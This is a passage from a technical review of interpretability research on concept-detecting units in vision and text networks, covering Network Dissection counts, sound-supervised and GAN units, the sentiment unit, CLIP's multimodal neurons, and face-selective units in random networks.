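Bau and colleagues report head detectors in the puzzle and colouring networks, but the one in the colouring network scores 0.038, which is below their cut-off. The two camera-movement networks appear to have no head detectors, because their lists put objects and body parts before textures, and neither list has a person or a head before the textures begin.

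If every unit is named after its best match, even when the match falls below the cut-off, 24 of the sound network's units are named after people, heads or hair, compared with 9 of the scene network's. Most of these matches are very weak, so this is only slight evidence that the sound network has more units that respond to people.

Scene classification can therefore produce a head detector, but scene labels aren't necessary, since the sound network has two head detectors of similar quality. Neither result shows that the units are selective for human faces. Broden merges labels across sources, so a cat's leg counts as a leg, and an animal's head may presumably count as a head. The head label also covers hair and ears. A test for face selectivity would compare a unit's responses to faces with its responses to other categories, which Network Dissection does not do.

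### Learning from sound

The sound network comes from *Ambient Sound Provides Supervision for Visual Learning* (Owens, Wu and colleagues, 2016). It is the most informative of the early self-supervised networks because its training target carries information about objects, even though no person labelled them.

Owens and colleagues used 360,000 videos from the photo-sharing site Flickr, mostly personal recordings, and took ten frames from each. For each frame, they summarised 3.75 seconds of the soundtrack in 502 numbers. They split the sound into 32 frequency bands, imitating the inner ear, and measured each band's average loudness, how much it varied, how fast it fluctuated and how closely it followed other bands. The summary ignores exact timing because a picture of a crowd suggests the sound of speech but not when each word comes.

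A clustering program then sorted the summaries into 30 groups of similar sounds. Owens and colleagues dropped the frames that fit their group poorly and trained an AlexNet-style network to predict a frame's group from the picture alone. Its predictions were correct 15.8% of the time, compared with 6.6% for always guessing the most common group. The score is modest, but a sound often comes from something outside the picture.

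The groups were related to what the frames showed. One contained indoor scenes with children, another large crowds, and another water. They work much like labels during training, but a program formed the groups without using the frames.

To find object units, Owens and colleagues adapted the 2014 procedure, using 200,000 frames from other videos and three raters per unit. A unit counted as object-selective if at least 60% of its top 60 frames contained the same object. They did the same for three other networks:

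| Training target | Object-selective units (of 256) |
|---|---|
| Scene labels | 117 |
| Sound | 91 |
| Tracking patches through video | 72 |
| Camera movement | 27 |

The tracking network's units mostly responded to textured surfaces such as grass, ground and water. The sound network had more units for distinct objects, especially people. One of the researchers marked which kinds of object have a characteristic sound, such as babies and waterfalls. The sound network had 49 units for such objects and the scene network had 26, even though the scene network had more object units overall. They listened to the 30 clips that most strongly activated each of the 49 units, and heard the object's sound in 43.7% of those clips.

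Training on a target that depends on sound gave more units for things that make sounds, which is good evidence for the task explanation. But the images also differ, because home videos contain more babies and crowds than the Places collection. The match between units and sounds could partly reflect what people film.

As a control, Owens and colleagues kept the method but replaced the sound summary with a summary of visual texture computed from the frame itself. The groups still contained similar-looking pictures that often shared objects, but the new network's units were rarely selective for objects and mostly responded to things like grass and water. The researchers think this is probably because the network could predict the texture groups by imitating the texture calculation, without learning anything more general. The sound of a car stays much the same whether the car is near or far,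 in sun or in shade, so predicting it requires responding to cars despite those changes.

This control nearly separates the effect of the task from the effect of regularities in the images. Both networks had the same architecture and learned from frames of the same videos without labels, but most of the object units disappeared when the computed target changed. If regularities in the images were enough to produce object units, the texture network should have had them too. The comparison is imperfect because dropping poorly fitting frames would have removed different frames for each network. Owens and colleagues also give no count for the texture network.

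The two ways of counting give very different results for the sound network. Raters found 91 object units in it, 78% of the 117 they found in the scene network. By Network Dissection, it had 7, or 14% of the scene network's 51. The scene networks may not be identical, but this can hardly explain the difference. IoU requires a unit to be active on the object's pixels across a varied image set, while raters needed only to see the same object in most of a unit's strongest responses.

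The count also depends on the test pictures. Owens and colleagues tested their units on home-video frames, the kind of picture the sound network had learned from. When they used pictures from ImageNet and a scene collection instead, the sound network's count fell from 91 to 67. The tracking network's count fell only from 72 to 61, so the sound network's lead shrank from 19 units to 6. Broden has no home videos, so it may undercount the sound network's detectors, while the home-video frames may have led to an overcount.

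### Mixing the units together

All these counts rest on the assumption that single units are the right thing to examine. Bau and colleagues quote an influential earlier finding that random combinations of units are just as interpretable as the units themselves. If so, a "car unit" would not be special, and the number of detectors would be weak evidence of what training does to individual units.

They tested this by rotating a layer. In a layer with two units, one for cars (*c*) and one for trees (*t*), a 45-degree rotation replaces them with (*c* + *t*)/√2 and (*t* − *c*)/√2. The new values contain the same information, because *c* and *t* can be recovered from them, but neither is a detector for cars or for trees. Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation in 256 dimensions to all 256 units of the last convolutional layer of a scene-trained AlexNet, then scored the 256 mixtures as if they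 were units.

The mixtures matched 80% fewer distinct concepts than the original units. With partial rotations, the number fell steadily as the rotation increased. In a later version of the experiment, Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on a network trained on scenes and ten times on one trained on ImageNet, and the number of concepts dropped in both.

The rotation does not harm the network's ability to recognise scenes. In theory, the layers above could undo it. Zhou and colleagues checked this by freezing the lower layers of a network with 50.3% accuracy and retraining the upper layers from scratch. Accuracy rose to 51.9% with the original units and to 51.7% with the rotated ones.

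Single units therefore match concepts more often than random combinations of units do. But the result also limits how much the task can explain. A network with 80% fewer detectors can do the same task equally well, so the task requires information about beds and lamps somewhere in the layer, but not a separate unit for each. Something else must favour putting a concept in one unit. Part of the reason may be that AlexNet applies its non-linear step to each unit separately, so units and mixtures of units are not interchangeable during training. If so, architecture helps detectors form even when the task determines which concepts they match.

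The rotation also gives a baseline, since losing 80% of 61 concepts would leave about 12. The "ego-motion" network has 13 and "learning by moving" has 16, so their single units are hardly better aligned with Broden's concepts than random mixtures of a scene network's units. Some of these mixtures are still detectors. In a fully rotated fourth layer, MIT CSAIL counts 49 detectors among the 384 units, covering 17 concepts, including trees, cars and wheels.

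### Captions and retraining

Zhou and colleagues also tested captions, a form of supervision between category labels and no labels. They used pictures with five human-written captions each to train an 18-layer ResNet from scratch, so that a second network could write captions from its output. Many object detectors formed in the ResNet.

So a fixed list of classes isn't necessary. But captions are still closer to labels than to self-supervision, and they arguably give the network more information about objects than a scene label does. The result also comes from a ResNet. ResNets had more detectors than AlexNet under labelled training too, so a direct comparison with the self-supervised AlexNets would be unfair.

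They also took a network trained on one set of labels and trained it further on the other. Of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer, 139 kept their concept when the network went from ImageNet to scene labels, and 135 when it went from scene labels to ImageNet. So 46% and 47% of the units changed.

Many of the changes suit the new task. When training switched to scenes, two dog units came to detect horses and cows, which appear in scenes such as pastures. When training switched in the other direction, several units became dog detectors. One unit changed from detecting white dogs to detecting waterfalls, which is better explained by appearance than by meaning. Of the 117 units that changed after the switch to scenes, 47 moved to a concept with a similar shape, 31 to one with a similar texture, 18 to one with a similar colour, and only 13 to a similar type of object.

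This shows that a unit's concept depends on what the network is learning to do, and that training tends to reuse whatever visual pattern the unit already responds to. The label explanation and the task explanation both predict this. The explanation from image regularities fits less well, but it remains possible because the photographs changed along with the labels.

It is also unclear how many units would have changed with more training on the original task. A unit can start detecting a different concept while the labels and images stay the same. In the scene network, unit 108 detected roads early in training and airplanes by the end. The airplane detector seems to have developed from a response to something like runways.

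### Stricter tests of the same units

The doubts that Gale and colleagues raised about the 2014 object detectors apply to these counts too.

Their clearest example is a unit in AlexNet's sixth layer. Of the 60 pictures that activated it most, 59 showed monarch butterflies, so it would be an excellent monarch detector by the 2014 criterion. But those 59 were only 5% of the 1,241 monarch pictures in the test set, and 72 of the 1,241 did not activate the unit at all.

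Lowering the threshold catches more butterflies but lets in other pictures. To choose the best compromise, Gale and colleagues maximised this quantity, called informedness:

(share of butterfly pictures above the threshold) + (share of other pictures below it) − 1

A perfect detector scores 1 and a useless one scores 0. The butterfly unit scored 0.82, even though more than 99% of the pictures above the threshold were reportedly not monarchs.

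They then looked at 49 units that Network Dissection had named bus detectors, in two deeper architectures trained on scenes or objects. Their test set had 100,000 ImageNet pictures, 300 of them labelled as buses. Even for the best unit, only 58 of the 100 pictures that activated it most were buses. A unit's IoU score was also a poor predictor of how many buses were in its top 100. The unit with the highest IoU, 0.17, had 27, and one that scored 0.11 had none.

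Some of this severity comes from how rare the categories are. Suppose a unit responds to 90% of monarchs and only 10% of everything else. In a set of 721,536 pictures, it would respond to about 1,100 monarchs and 72,000 other pictures, so 98% of its responses would be false alarms even though it separates the two groups well. Similarly, 58 buses in the top 100 is nearly 200 times the rate expected by chance. ImageNet also gives each picture only one label, so a bus in the background of a street scene would count as a mistake.

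Gale and colleagues accept that how selective a unit must be to count as a "detector" is a question of terminology, but the term can also mislead. Most readers told that a network has a bus detector will assume that the unit usually responds to buses and usually doesn't respond to other things, and these units don't meet the second condition.

For comparing training tasks, it matters more whether a stricter standard would change the order of the networks. Gale and colleagues tested only networks trained on labels, so their results can't settle this. Zhou and colleagues report that the order stays the same at other IoU cut-offs. The unit lists are consistent with that finding. With a cut-off of about 0.10, the scene network keeps 11 object detectors and the sound network keeps none.

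That preserves the gap, but it weakens the case that detectors form without labels. The sound network's car and head units score between 0.05 and 0.06, close to the minimum of 0.04. Someone who thinks that minimum is too lenient can reasonably say that the 2017 comparison found no good object detectors in the sound network. Owens and colleagues' raters found many units that responded most strongly to objects, but their method used only the strongest responses, which Gale and colleagues object to.

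### How much of the gap is due to labels

The 2017 comparison found that, among the AlexNets available then, those trained on labels had many more object detectors. This is often read as evidence that labels create the detectors, but almost everything except the basic architecture also varied between the networks.

In some of the comparisons, the networks were trained on different kinds of images. The sound network learned from home videos and the scene network from photographs of places. The colouring network is a better match for the ImageNet one because it learned from ImageNet photographs with the labels removed. It still had few object detectors, so different images can't explain the whole gap. But colouring may not require detecting objects, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of labels from the effect of the task's demands.

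Training recipes differed even within the AlexNet family. Owens and colleagues used batch normalization, which reduced the number of detectors when Zhou and colleagues added it to a scene network. A scene network trained without dropout, which switches off random units during training, had more texture detectors and fewer object detectors. The self-supervised networks showed the same kind of shift, but here the labels were unchanged.

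The most serious problem is probably that self-supervised training was weak at the time. Owens and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each network's features to recognise 20 kinds of object, and measured its mean average precision, a score out of 100 that is higher when the right pictures are ranked first. Features from the last convolutional stage scored 65.6 for ImageNet training and 63.2 for scene training, but 45.8 for sound, 42.2 for tracking and 31.1 for camera movement. The three self-supervised networks rank in the same order by the number of object units the raters found.

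Bau and colleagues found a similar relation between accuracy and the number of object detectors across their networks, with those trained with and without labels forming two separate clusters. A network that has learned little about objects, for whatever reason, can't have many units that detect them. The low counts may therefore reflect poor training methods rather than the absence of labels itself.

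Useful features don't guarantee object units. A network trained to predict the relative position of two image patches scored 46.7, slightly better than the sound network. Yet Owens and colleagues found that many of its units responded to a position in the picture, such as the upper-left corner, because knowing where a patch is helps with that task. Its information about objects was presumably spread over many units.

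The results from these years fit the task explanation better than the claim that people must supply the labels. No person made the sound groups, yet training on them produced many units that raters could name, while training on a texture target computed from the same videos produced few. Human labels produced more than either, but they also carried far more information about objects than any computed target then in use. Self-supervised methods that rival labelled training in accuracy became common around 2020 and allow a fairer comparison.

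## Detectors in image generators and text-trained networks, 2017 to 2021

In 2020, Bau and colleagues tested whether units like the airplane unit depend on scene labels. They used the same segmentation model and thresholds to score the place-naming network and a network that had learned to generate pictures of kitchens without any labels.

### Objects in the scene classifier

The place-naming network is a VGG-16 network trained on 1.80 million photographs, each labelled with one of 365 scenes. It classifies 53.3% of new photographs correctly, compared with 0.27% by guessing. Units in its last convolutional layer match 51 kinds of object, 22 kinds of object part, 12 materials and 8 colours. Two layers earlier, units match only 28 kinds of object but slightly more kinds of part (25). Many of the whole-object units therefore form close to the output.

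Five of the 365 labels concern aviation, but photographs with these labels don't always show an airplane. Even so, unit 150 matches airplanes with an IoU of 9.0%, more than twice the 4% cut-off.

Bau and colleagues then tested the unit on ImageNet photographs, which were not part of its training data. They counted a photograph as showing an airplane if the unit's highest activation passed 23.4, and checked the results against ImageNet's "airliner" and "warplane" labels. The unit's balanced accuracy was 85.6%, compared with 50% for guessing. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of airplane photographs that pass the threshold and the share of other photographs that don't.

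### How often the airplane unit is wrong

A score of 85.6% sounds like a reliable detector, but most photographs don't show airplanes. Suppose both rates are 85.6%, and 2 photographs in every 1,000 show an airplane, as they would if ImageNet's 1,000 categories were equally common. In a million photographs:

- 2,000 show airplanes, and the unit responds to 0.856 × 2,000 = 1,712 of them.
- 998,000 show something else, and the unit responds to 0.144 × 998,000 = 143,712 of them.
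- The share of its alarms that are right is 1,712 ÷ (1,712 + 143,712), or about 1.2%.

So roughly 99 alarms in 100 would be false. The exact figure depends on the share of airplanes the unit catches and the share of other images it rejects, which balanced accuracy averages together. If the unit caught only 75% of airplanes but rejected 96.2% of everything else, its balanced accuracy would be the same and 3.8% of its alarms would be right. Either way, most of its alarms would be false, the same weakness that Gale and colleagues found in other units.

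However, the share of correct alarms depends heavily on how common airplanes are in the collection. If half the photographs showed airplanes, 86% of the unit's alarms would be right. In any collection, an alarm multiplies the odds of an airplane by about six (0.856 ÷ 0.144). Nobody could rely on that clue alone, but a scene classifier can make good use of it because it combines hundreds of units.

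On the informedness scale from the previous section, where a perfect detector scores 1, the airplane unit (unit 150) scores 0.71. AlexNet's monarch butterfly unit scored 0.82, and "monarch" was one of AlexNet's training labels. The two units come from different networks and layers, so the gap between their scores means little, but the airplane unit isn't obviously a much worse detector than a unit whose concept people labelled.

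### Removing units from the classifier

To see whether the network uses its object units, Bau and colleagues set some of them to zero, without retraining, and measured how well the network could still tell one kind of scene from all the others. They ranked the 512 units in the last convolutional layer by how much accuracy on the training photographs fell when they removed each one alone, and then tested sets of units on new photographs. These are the results for "ski resort":

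| Units removed | Telling ski resorts from other scenes (chance: 50%) | Naming all 365 scenes (chance: 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| All except those 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Removing just the top four units, which match snow, mountains, houses and trees, lowered the ski resort score to 64.0%. Other scenes gave similar results. On average across all 365 scenes, removing a scene's 20 most important units lowered accuracy to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 instead lowered it by only 3.6 points.

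This shows that the network relies mostly on a few units to recognize each scene. It doesn't show that the units are named correctly, because Bau and colleagues chose the 20 units by their effect on accuracy, whatever concept they matched. In a separate measurement, units that ranked among the top four for many scenes also tended to match a concept more closely, while units that mattered to one scene or none were harder to interpret. That fits the 2014 argument that a lamp unit is useful because it helps the network recognize several kinds of room. This is good evidence that concept units are useful for the task, but people's labels defined the task here, so we can't tell whether the units formed because of the task or because of the labels.

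An attack on the network gave further evidence that the units affect its classifications. An algorithm changed the pixels of a ski resort photograph so slightly that a person would see no difference, and the network classified it as a bedroom. The snow, mountain, house and tree units became less active, while units for beds, heads and sofas became active in places where the photograph showed none of these. A unit that matches a concept across ordinary photographs can stop matching it when an input is designed to fool the network.

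### How an image generator learns

The kitchen network is a generative adversarial network (GAN), which consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers into a picture. The discriminator receives either a real photograph or a generated picture and estimates which it is. Training adjusts the discriminator to tell the two apart and the generator to produce pictures that the discriminator classifies as photographs. As the discriminator improves, the generator has to produce more realistic pictures.

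The discriminator learns from the labels "real" and "generated", but no person has to supply them because the program records where each picture came from. Neither network is given labels for ovens. The pressure to draw ovens comes from the discriminator, which could easily reject a kitchen with half an oven floating in the air.

The generator that Bau and colleagues studied passes 512 random numbers through 15 convolutional layers to produce a picture 256 pixels square. Unlike a classifier's units, which respond to an existing picture, a generator's units become active before the picture exists. A unit whose activity correlates with lamp shades is therefore part of the calculation that draws them, and can't be detecting them. "Detector" is the wrong word for a generator's units, and "object unit" is more accurate.

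### Object units in the generator

Bau and colleagues scored each unit by comparing its active region with the objects that the segmentation model found in the finished picture. The layer with the most matching units was in the middle of the generator. Of its 512 units, 19 matched objects, 41 matched parts of objects, 6 matched colours and 1 matched a material, for a total of 67.

The oven and chair units matched ovens of various styles and stools of different colours, so they weren't tied to one pattern of pixels. An object rarely depended on a single unit. Unit 314 matched parts of windows, and a threshold on its activation predicted with 78.2% accuracy whether a generated picture would contain a large window, compared with 50% for guessing. Many pictures had a large window even though unit 314 was inactive, so other units can presumably produce windows too.

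*GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) studied generators trained on several other kinds of scene and found much higher scores, including an IoU of 0.34 for a table unit in a dining room generator and 0.29 for a sofa unit in a living room generator. These scores aren't comparable with the airplane unit's 0.09, because the two studies set thresholds differently. The 2018 study chose the threshold for each pairing of unit and concept that made the unit's activity most informative about the concept, whereas the 2020 study used the top 1% of activations for every unit. A flexible threshold removes the cap that a fixed one puts on scores for large objects.

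They also compared the automatic names with human descriptions. For each of 512 units in the living room generator, five to nine workers looked at the active regions in a set of pictures and described them in a word or two. At least half of the answers agreed for 201 units. The automatic method also gave a confident name to 154 of these, using the same word as the workers for 104, and most of the differences were slight, such as "ottoman" for "sofa". Another unit consistently responded to the white bars above and below letterboxed pictures, but it got no confident name because the segmentation model's fixed vocabulary had no category for such bars.

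### Making trees vanish and doors appear

If generator units help to draw objects, then changing the units should change the objects. In the 2018 study, Bau and colleagues measured this with a quantity called the average causal effect:

effect = (average area of the object with the units forced on) − (average area with the units set to zero)

They divided each area by the object's usual area to compare rare and common objects. A large effect means that the units control how much of the object appears, which a high IoU alone can't establish.

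In their 2020 study, Bau and colleagues tested a generator trained on 1.26 million photographs of church exteriors. When they removed the 20 units that best matched trees, the area covered by trees fell by 53.3%, averaged over 10,000 generated pictures. The buildings stayed the same, and walls and windows appeared where trees had hidden them. The researchers then set 20 door units to high values at particular positions. New doors appeared on buildings, especially where there was already a window, and their size and style suited the building. It was almost impossible to add a door to the sky or a tree.

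These results show that the units contribute to drawing the objects, but removing the 20 best tree units still left nearly half of the tree area. Either the concept is spread over more units, or the remaining units can partly make up for the missing ones. Some objects were even harder to remove. In the 2018 study, removing 20 units chosen for their effect on an object erased most of the people, curtains and windows from pictures of conference rooms, but tables and chairs only became smaller or sparser. Windows in bedrooms were as hard to remove as tables and chairs in conference rooms. Bau and colleagues suggest that the generator has learned which objects are optional in a room, and that chairs are not optional in a conference room. They didn't test this explanation, and another possibility is that more units help to draw chairs because there are more chairs to draw.

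### Comparing the two networks

It's tempting to set the classifier's 51 against the generator's 19 and conclude that labels roughly tripled the number of detectors. But the two numbers count different things, and nearly everything else about the comparison differs as well:

| | Scene classifier | Kitchen generator |
|---|---|---|
| What the number counts | 51 distinct kinds of object | 19 units, some sharing an object |
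| Training photographs | 1.80 million, of 365 kinds of scene | 2.21 million, all of kitchens |
| Pictures used for scoring | New photographs | The generator's own pictures |
| Role of a unit | Responds to a picture | Helps to produce a picture |

A generator trained only on pictures of kitchens would not be expected to form a unit for airplanes or snow, with or without labels. The choice of network also matters. A GAN's discriminator takes images as input, as a classifier does, so its units would have been the natural counterpart to the classifier's. In the 2018 study, Bau and colleagues say they focused on the generator because it has to represent everything needed to imitate the photographs, while the discriminator only has to learn what distinguishes generated images from real ones. That is a good reason to study generators, but it leaves open whether unlabelled training of this kind produces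 units that recognise objects.

Still, the generator had dozens of concept units despite being trained without labels, whereas the simplest version of the label explanation predicts few or none. These units also affected the objects they were named after. So a network can organise part of its calculation around objects without being told which objects a picture contains.

In the 2018 study, Bau and colleagues also compared a basic generator with a version whose discriminator received an extra measurement of how much the pictures in a batch varied. This makes it harder for a generator to succeed by producing similar pictures. The second generator's units matched over 40% more kinds of object, part and material. Neither version used labels, so labels can't explain the increase. The large effect of a stricter discriminator suggests that regularities in the photographs weren't enough by themselves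 to explain why the units formed. But the pictures also became more realistic, so the extra units may reflect better training in general, as with the weak self-supervised networks of 2016 and 2017.

### Who chose the kitchens

The kitchen photographs come from LSUN, the collection that people helped to sort. Yu, Seff and colleagues (2015), in *LSUN*, describe the process. They searched Google Images for each category name combined with adjectives such as "messy" or "sunny", which gave close to 100 million candidates per category. Then they repeated these steps:

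1. Draw a random sample of the candidates and ask paid workers about each one, for example "Is this a kitchen". Keep an answer only if two workers agree.
2. Train a classifier on those answers and run it on all the remaining candidates.
3. Accept the images that score above a level where 95% are correct, reject those below a level that only 1% of the correct images fall under, and send the rest to the next round.

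The workers also had to reject cartoons, collages and images with obtrusive text. On average, more than 90% of the accepted images belonged to their category. Yu and colleagues built the classifiers on AlexNet and GoogLeNet, two networks that researchers usually train on ImageNet's labels, so earlier labels probably also helped to choose the photographs.

Every photograph in the kitchen generator's training set has the same label, "kitchen", so the label can't help the generator tell one kitchen from another, or an oven from a cabinet. In that sense, its units formed without labels. But sorting the photographs by type of room determined which objects appeared repeatedly in the training set, and the units correspond to those objects. In the 2018 study, the kitchen generator had units for stoves, cabinets and the legs of tall stools, while the conference room generator had separate units for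 a person's head and body.

A purer test would train a generator on an unsorted mixture of photographs. That generator might form fewer object units simply because the task is harder, which would show the value of sorting the pictures rather than of telling the network what each one contains. The church and kitchen generators therefore support the fairly narrow claim that once people have gathered pictures of one kind of place, a network needs no further labels to form units for many of the objects in it.

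### A sentiment unit in a network that reads reviews

Networks can also be trained on text without labels, because each piece of text can serve as the target for the text before it. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews. The network reads a review one byte at a time, which in English is one character. After each character, it updates 4,096 units and estimates the probability of every possible next character. Training took about a month. By the end, the network's loss was 1.12 bits per character, equivalent to giving the correct next character a probability of about 46% on average (geometric mean).

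Radford and colleagues then used the units to judge whether reviews were positive or negative. They trained a simple classifier on labelled reviews, with a penalty that favours relying on few units, and noticed that a single unit tracked sentiment very closely. After the network read film reviews from the website IMDB, the unit's values fell into two clusters, one for positive reviews and one for negative. These are the accuracies on IMDB:

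| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Sentiment unit alone, with a threshold | 92.30% |
| All 4,096 units | 92.88% |
| An earlier supervised method using short word sequences | 91.87% |
| Best published method at the time | 94.09% |

The other 4,095 units added only 0.58 points, so almost everything the network retained about a review's sentiment was in one unit. This is a much clearer result than any of the vision studies had found for an unlabeled concept. Positive and negative reviews are also both common, so false alarms don't overwhelm the unit's correct detections, as they did for the airplane unit.

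To test whether the unit affects what the network writes, Radford and colleagues fixed the unit's value at +1 or −1 while the network generated reviews. At +1 it produced sentences such as "Best hammock ever!", and at −1 it produced complaints about broken products and wasted money. Some of the negative reviews still contained positive sentences. The researchers think this may reflect the training data, which has more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews.

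As with the face unit of 2011, the researchers needed human labels to find the unit and set its threshold. Those labels came after training, so they can't have caused the unit to form. Choosing one unit out of 4,096 is not a serious problem, because an unrelated unit would not reach 92% accuracy on thousands of new reviews by chance.

Radford and colleagues call the reason the sentiment unit formed an open question. They suggest the task explanation, that sentiment is very useful for predicting the rest of a review. For example, the next sentence is easier to guess if the reviewer is known to be angry. They also suggest that the architecture may help to put the concept in one unit, because this type of network multiplies its units' values one by one instead of mixing them. The rotation experiment on AlexNet is also evidence that architecture may play this role.

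The training data mattered too. Radford and colleagues chose product reviews because they wanted a network that represents sentiment well, and they argue that a network trained on novels couldn't be expected to preserve a review's exact sentiment. Their network had never seen image captions, and it did much worse at judging how closely related two of them were. So the sentiment unit, like the oven units, formed during training on data that people had chosen because the concept was everywhere in it.

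### Units for people in CLIP

By 2021, researchers were also training vision networks on the text that accompanies pictures online. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, which consists of an image network and a text network that each turn their input into a list of numbers. Each training step uses 32,768 pictures with their texts. It adjusts both networks to make the numbers for each picture and its own text more similar, and the numbers for the other combinations, about 1.07 billion of them, less similar. This is contrastive training, except that it pairs a picture with a piece of text instead of an altered copy of itself. CLIP learned from 400 million picture-text pairs.

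*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) examined units on the image side. OpenAI's summary of the research, *multimodal neurons*, describes a Spider-Man unit that responds to a picture of a spider, to the comic-book hero in costume or in a drawing, and to a picture of the written word "spider". Other units respond to photographs, drawings and the printed names of particular public figures. For contrast, the paper shows a unit for people from Inception v1, an earlier image classifier, that responds to photographs of faces but not noticeably to drawings of faces or to text.

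They inspected 50 sampled units from CLIP's last convolutional layer and judged 76% (±12 points) interpretable. Another 18% responded to several unrelated things that were each interpretable, and they couldn't make sense of the remaining 6%. These percentages rest on judgements of examples, so they can't be compared with counts based on IoU.

Goh and colleagues studied the unit for Donald Trump more closely. He was the only person with a unit in every version of CLIP they examined. They sorted about 650 images by hand, by content and by how strongly each activated the unit. Over 90% of the images that activated it by more than 30 standard deviations were related to Trump. The unit responded more weakly to close associates such as Mike Pence. Like the 2014 precision scores, the 90% figure describes only the unit's strongest responses.

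These units are so informative about labels because they respond to written names. A photograph of a spider and a picture of the word "spider" look nothing alike, so a network that grouped images by appearance would be unlikely to form one unit for both. But both tend to come with text that mentions spiders, and CLIP's training favors a similar response to both. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* calls this "inverse grounding", meaning that the text side has abstract topics and the image side must develop visual counterparts to match them. An earlier version of CLIP, trained to predict the words of the text instead of matching images with text, had similar units, so the contrastive form of the task doesn't seem to be essential, though both versions learned from text.

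No one ran the obvious control, which was to train the same image network on the same pictures without the text. Online images include posters and comic covers that show a character together with its name, so the network could have learned some of the link between the two from the pictures alone. Goh and colleagues also say that earlier networks might contain similar units that nobody has found. Even so, this is probably the clearest case up to 2021 in which human words appear to have shaped which concepts the network formed units for.

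A unit that responds the same way to an object and its written name is a poor guide to which of them is in an image, so written words can cause misclassifications. When the researchers overlaid the word "iPod" several times on a picture of a meerkat, CLIP classified the picture as an iPod with 95.5% confidence.

Most of the people CLIP can recognise have no unit of their own, and each is represented by a combination of related units. OpenAI reports that CLIP can often recognise photographs taken in San Francisco, although the researchers found no San Francisco unit. Counting units would miss that concept, so a missing unit in any of the earlier comparisons does not show that the network lacks the concept.

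### Do captions and reviews count as labels?

There is no settled term for learning from pictures and text. In the CLIP paper, Radford and colleagues note that researchers have called very similar methods unsupervised, self-supervised, weakly supervised and supervised. They call their own method "natural language supervision".

Captions arguably count as labels, because they often name what is in the picture. CLIP can sort ImageNet photographs by comparing each one with the written names of the categories, and it matches the accuracy of the original ResNet-50 without using any of the 1.28 million labelled photographs that network learned from. CLIP must therefore have learned from text much of what it would have learned from the labels. People's categories also guided how Radford and colleagues collected the image-text pairs. They searched for text containing any of 500,000 queries, which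 included common words from Wikipedia and the titles of its more popular articles, and took up to 20,000 pairs for each query. If many readers look up a public figure, pictures of that person are more likely to be in the training set, which may be part of the reason CLIP has units that respond to some celebrities.

One argument against counting these texts as labels is that nobody wrote them to train a network or chose them from a fixed list of categories. Much of the text that accompanies online pictures is comment rather than description. One could see it as just another signal that comes with a picture, like the soundtrack of a home video. If anything people produce counts as a label, then photographs do too, because a person chose where to point the camera, and the distinction between labelled and unlabelled training would disappear.

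One way to decide whether a training target counts as a human-made label is to ask whether it would change if the pictures stayed the same but people divided the world into different categories. The soundtrack of a waterfall video isn't a label by this test, because the waterfall would sound the same. A caption is a label because it is written using people's categories. CLIP therefore belongs with the labelled networks, and its person units provide little evidence about what a network could learn from pictures alone. They do show that concept detectors can form even when the labels aren't a fixed list of classes.

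The test can't be applied to the review network, because the text is both the data and the target, so nobody can change one while holding the other fixed. The network had no labels in the strict sense of categories assigned to examples, since it was trained to predict the next character, not the number of stars. But a customer who writes "very disappointed" has already put the concept into words. The sentiment unit is therefore strong evidence that networks don't need people to mark examples as positive or negative, but much weaker evidence that a network could learn a human concept from data that people hadn't already described in human terms.

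Concepts learned from text can also apply to images. *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023) reports that some units in a network first trained only on text respond to particular content in images. It also shows that altering these units can remove a concept from the caption the network writes.

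## Face-selective units without training or without faces, 2019 to 2026

The previous sections described detectors in trained networks, including some trained only to colour photographs or predict the next character. If an untrained network with random weights also contained a face detector, the architecture would be enough to produce one, and labels, training tasks and training images would all be unnecessary. Early controls gave little sign of this. In the 2011 YouTube study, the best unit in a random network was barely better at classifying faces than always answering "no".

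Baek, Song and colleagues (2021) reached a different conclusion in *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*. They used networks with random weights as a model of a brain without experience, to study whether monkeys could have face-selective neurons before seeing any faces.

### Face-selective units in random networks

Baek and colleagues took the AlexNet design, removed its classification layers, and drew every remaining weight at random from a bell curve centred on zero. They did this 100 times and recorded the responses of the fifth and last convolutional layer.

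They counted each filter at each position as a separate unit, so the layer's 256 filters and 13 × 13 grid of positions gave 43,264 units. Most of the studies in earlier sections would have counted 256 units.

Their main image set had 260 grey pictures in each of six classes: faces, hands, horns, flowers, chairs and scrambled faces. They placed each object on a background of visual noise and matched the classes for brightness, contrast, size and position. They also checked that pictures in the same class were about as similar to each other as pictures in different classes. They used 200 pictures from each class to find face-selective units and kept the other 60 for later tests.

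A unit counted as face-selective if it responded more to faces than to any non-face class, with a *p*-value below 0.001 on a rank-sum test. This test sorts the responses to two sets of pictures from lowest to highest and checks whether one set tends to rank higher. A *p*-value below 0.001 means a difference this large would arise less than once in 1,000 tries if the unit responded to both sets the same way.

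On average, 250 units in a random network passed (standard deviation 63), or 0.58% of the layer. The share was under 0.05% in each of the first two layers and about 0.5% in the third and fourth. Baek and colleagues concluded that random weights can produce face selectivity, but only after several layers of processing.

### Chance and low-level differences

A threshold of 0.001 lets some units pass by chance, and Baek and colleagues did not correct for the number of units they tested. If no unit had any preference, about 43,264 × 0.001 = 43 would pass a single comparison. That is an upper estimate for face-selective units, because half of the 43 would respond less to faces, and a face-selective unit must respond more to faces than to every other class. The 250 units found are at least about six times what chance would produce, so they really do respond differently to the face pictures.

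But a real difference in response may have little to do with faces. The test detects any systematic difference between two sets of pictures, and pictures of different objects always differ in some way. Faces are roundish, with darker patches at the eyes and mouth, while chairs have straight edges and gaps. A random filter adds up light and dark areas with arbitrary weights, so among thousands of filters at different positions, some will happen to give higher totals for the arrangement that faces share. Matching the average brightness and contrast of the classes doesn't prevent this, because the arrangement of light and dark still differs.

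The difference can also be small. With 200 pictures in each class, a unit passes one comparison if a random face activates it more than a random picture from the other class about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a unit with no preference. With more pictures, units with even weaker preferences would pass.

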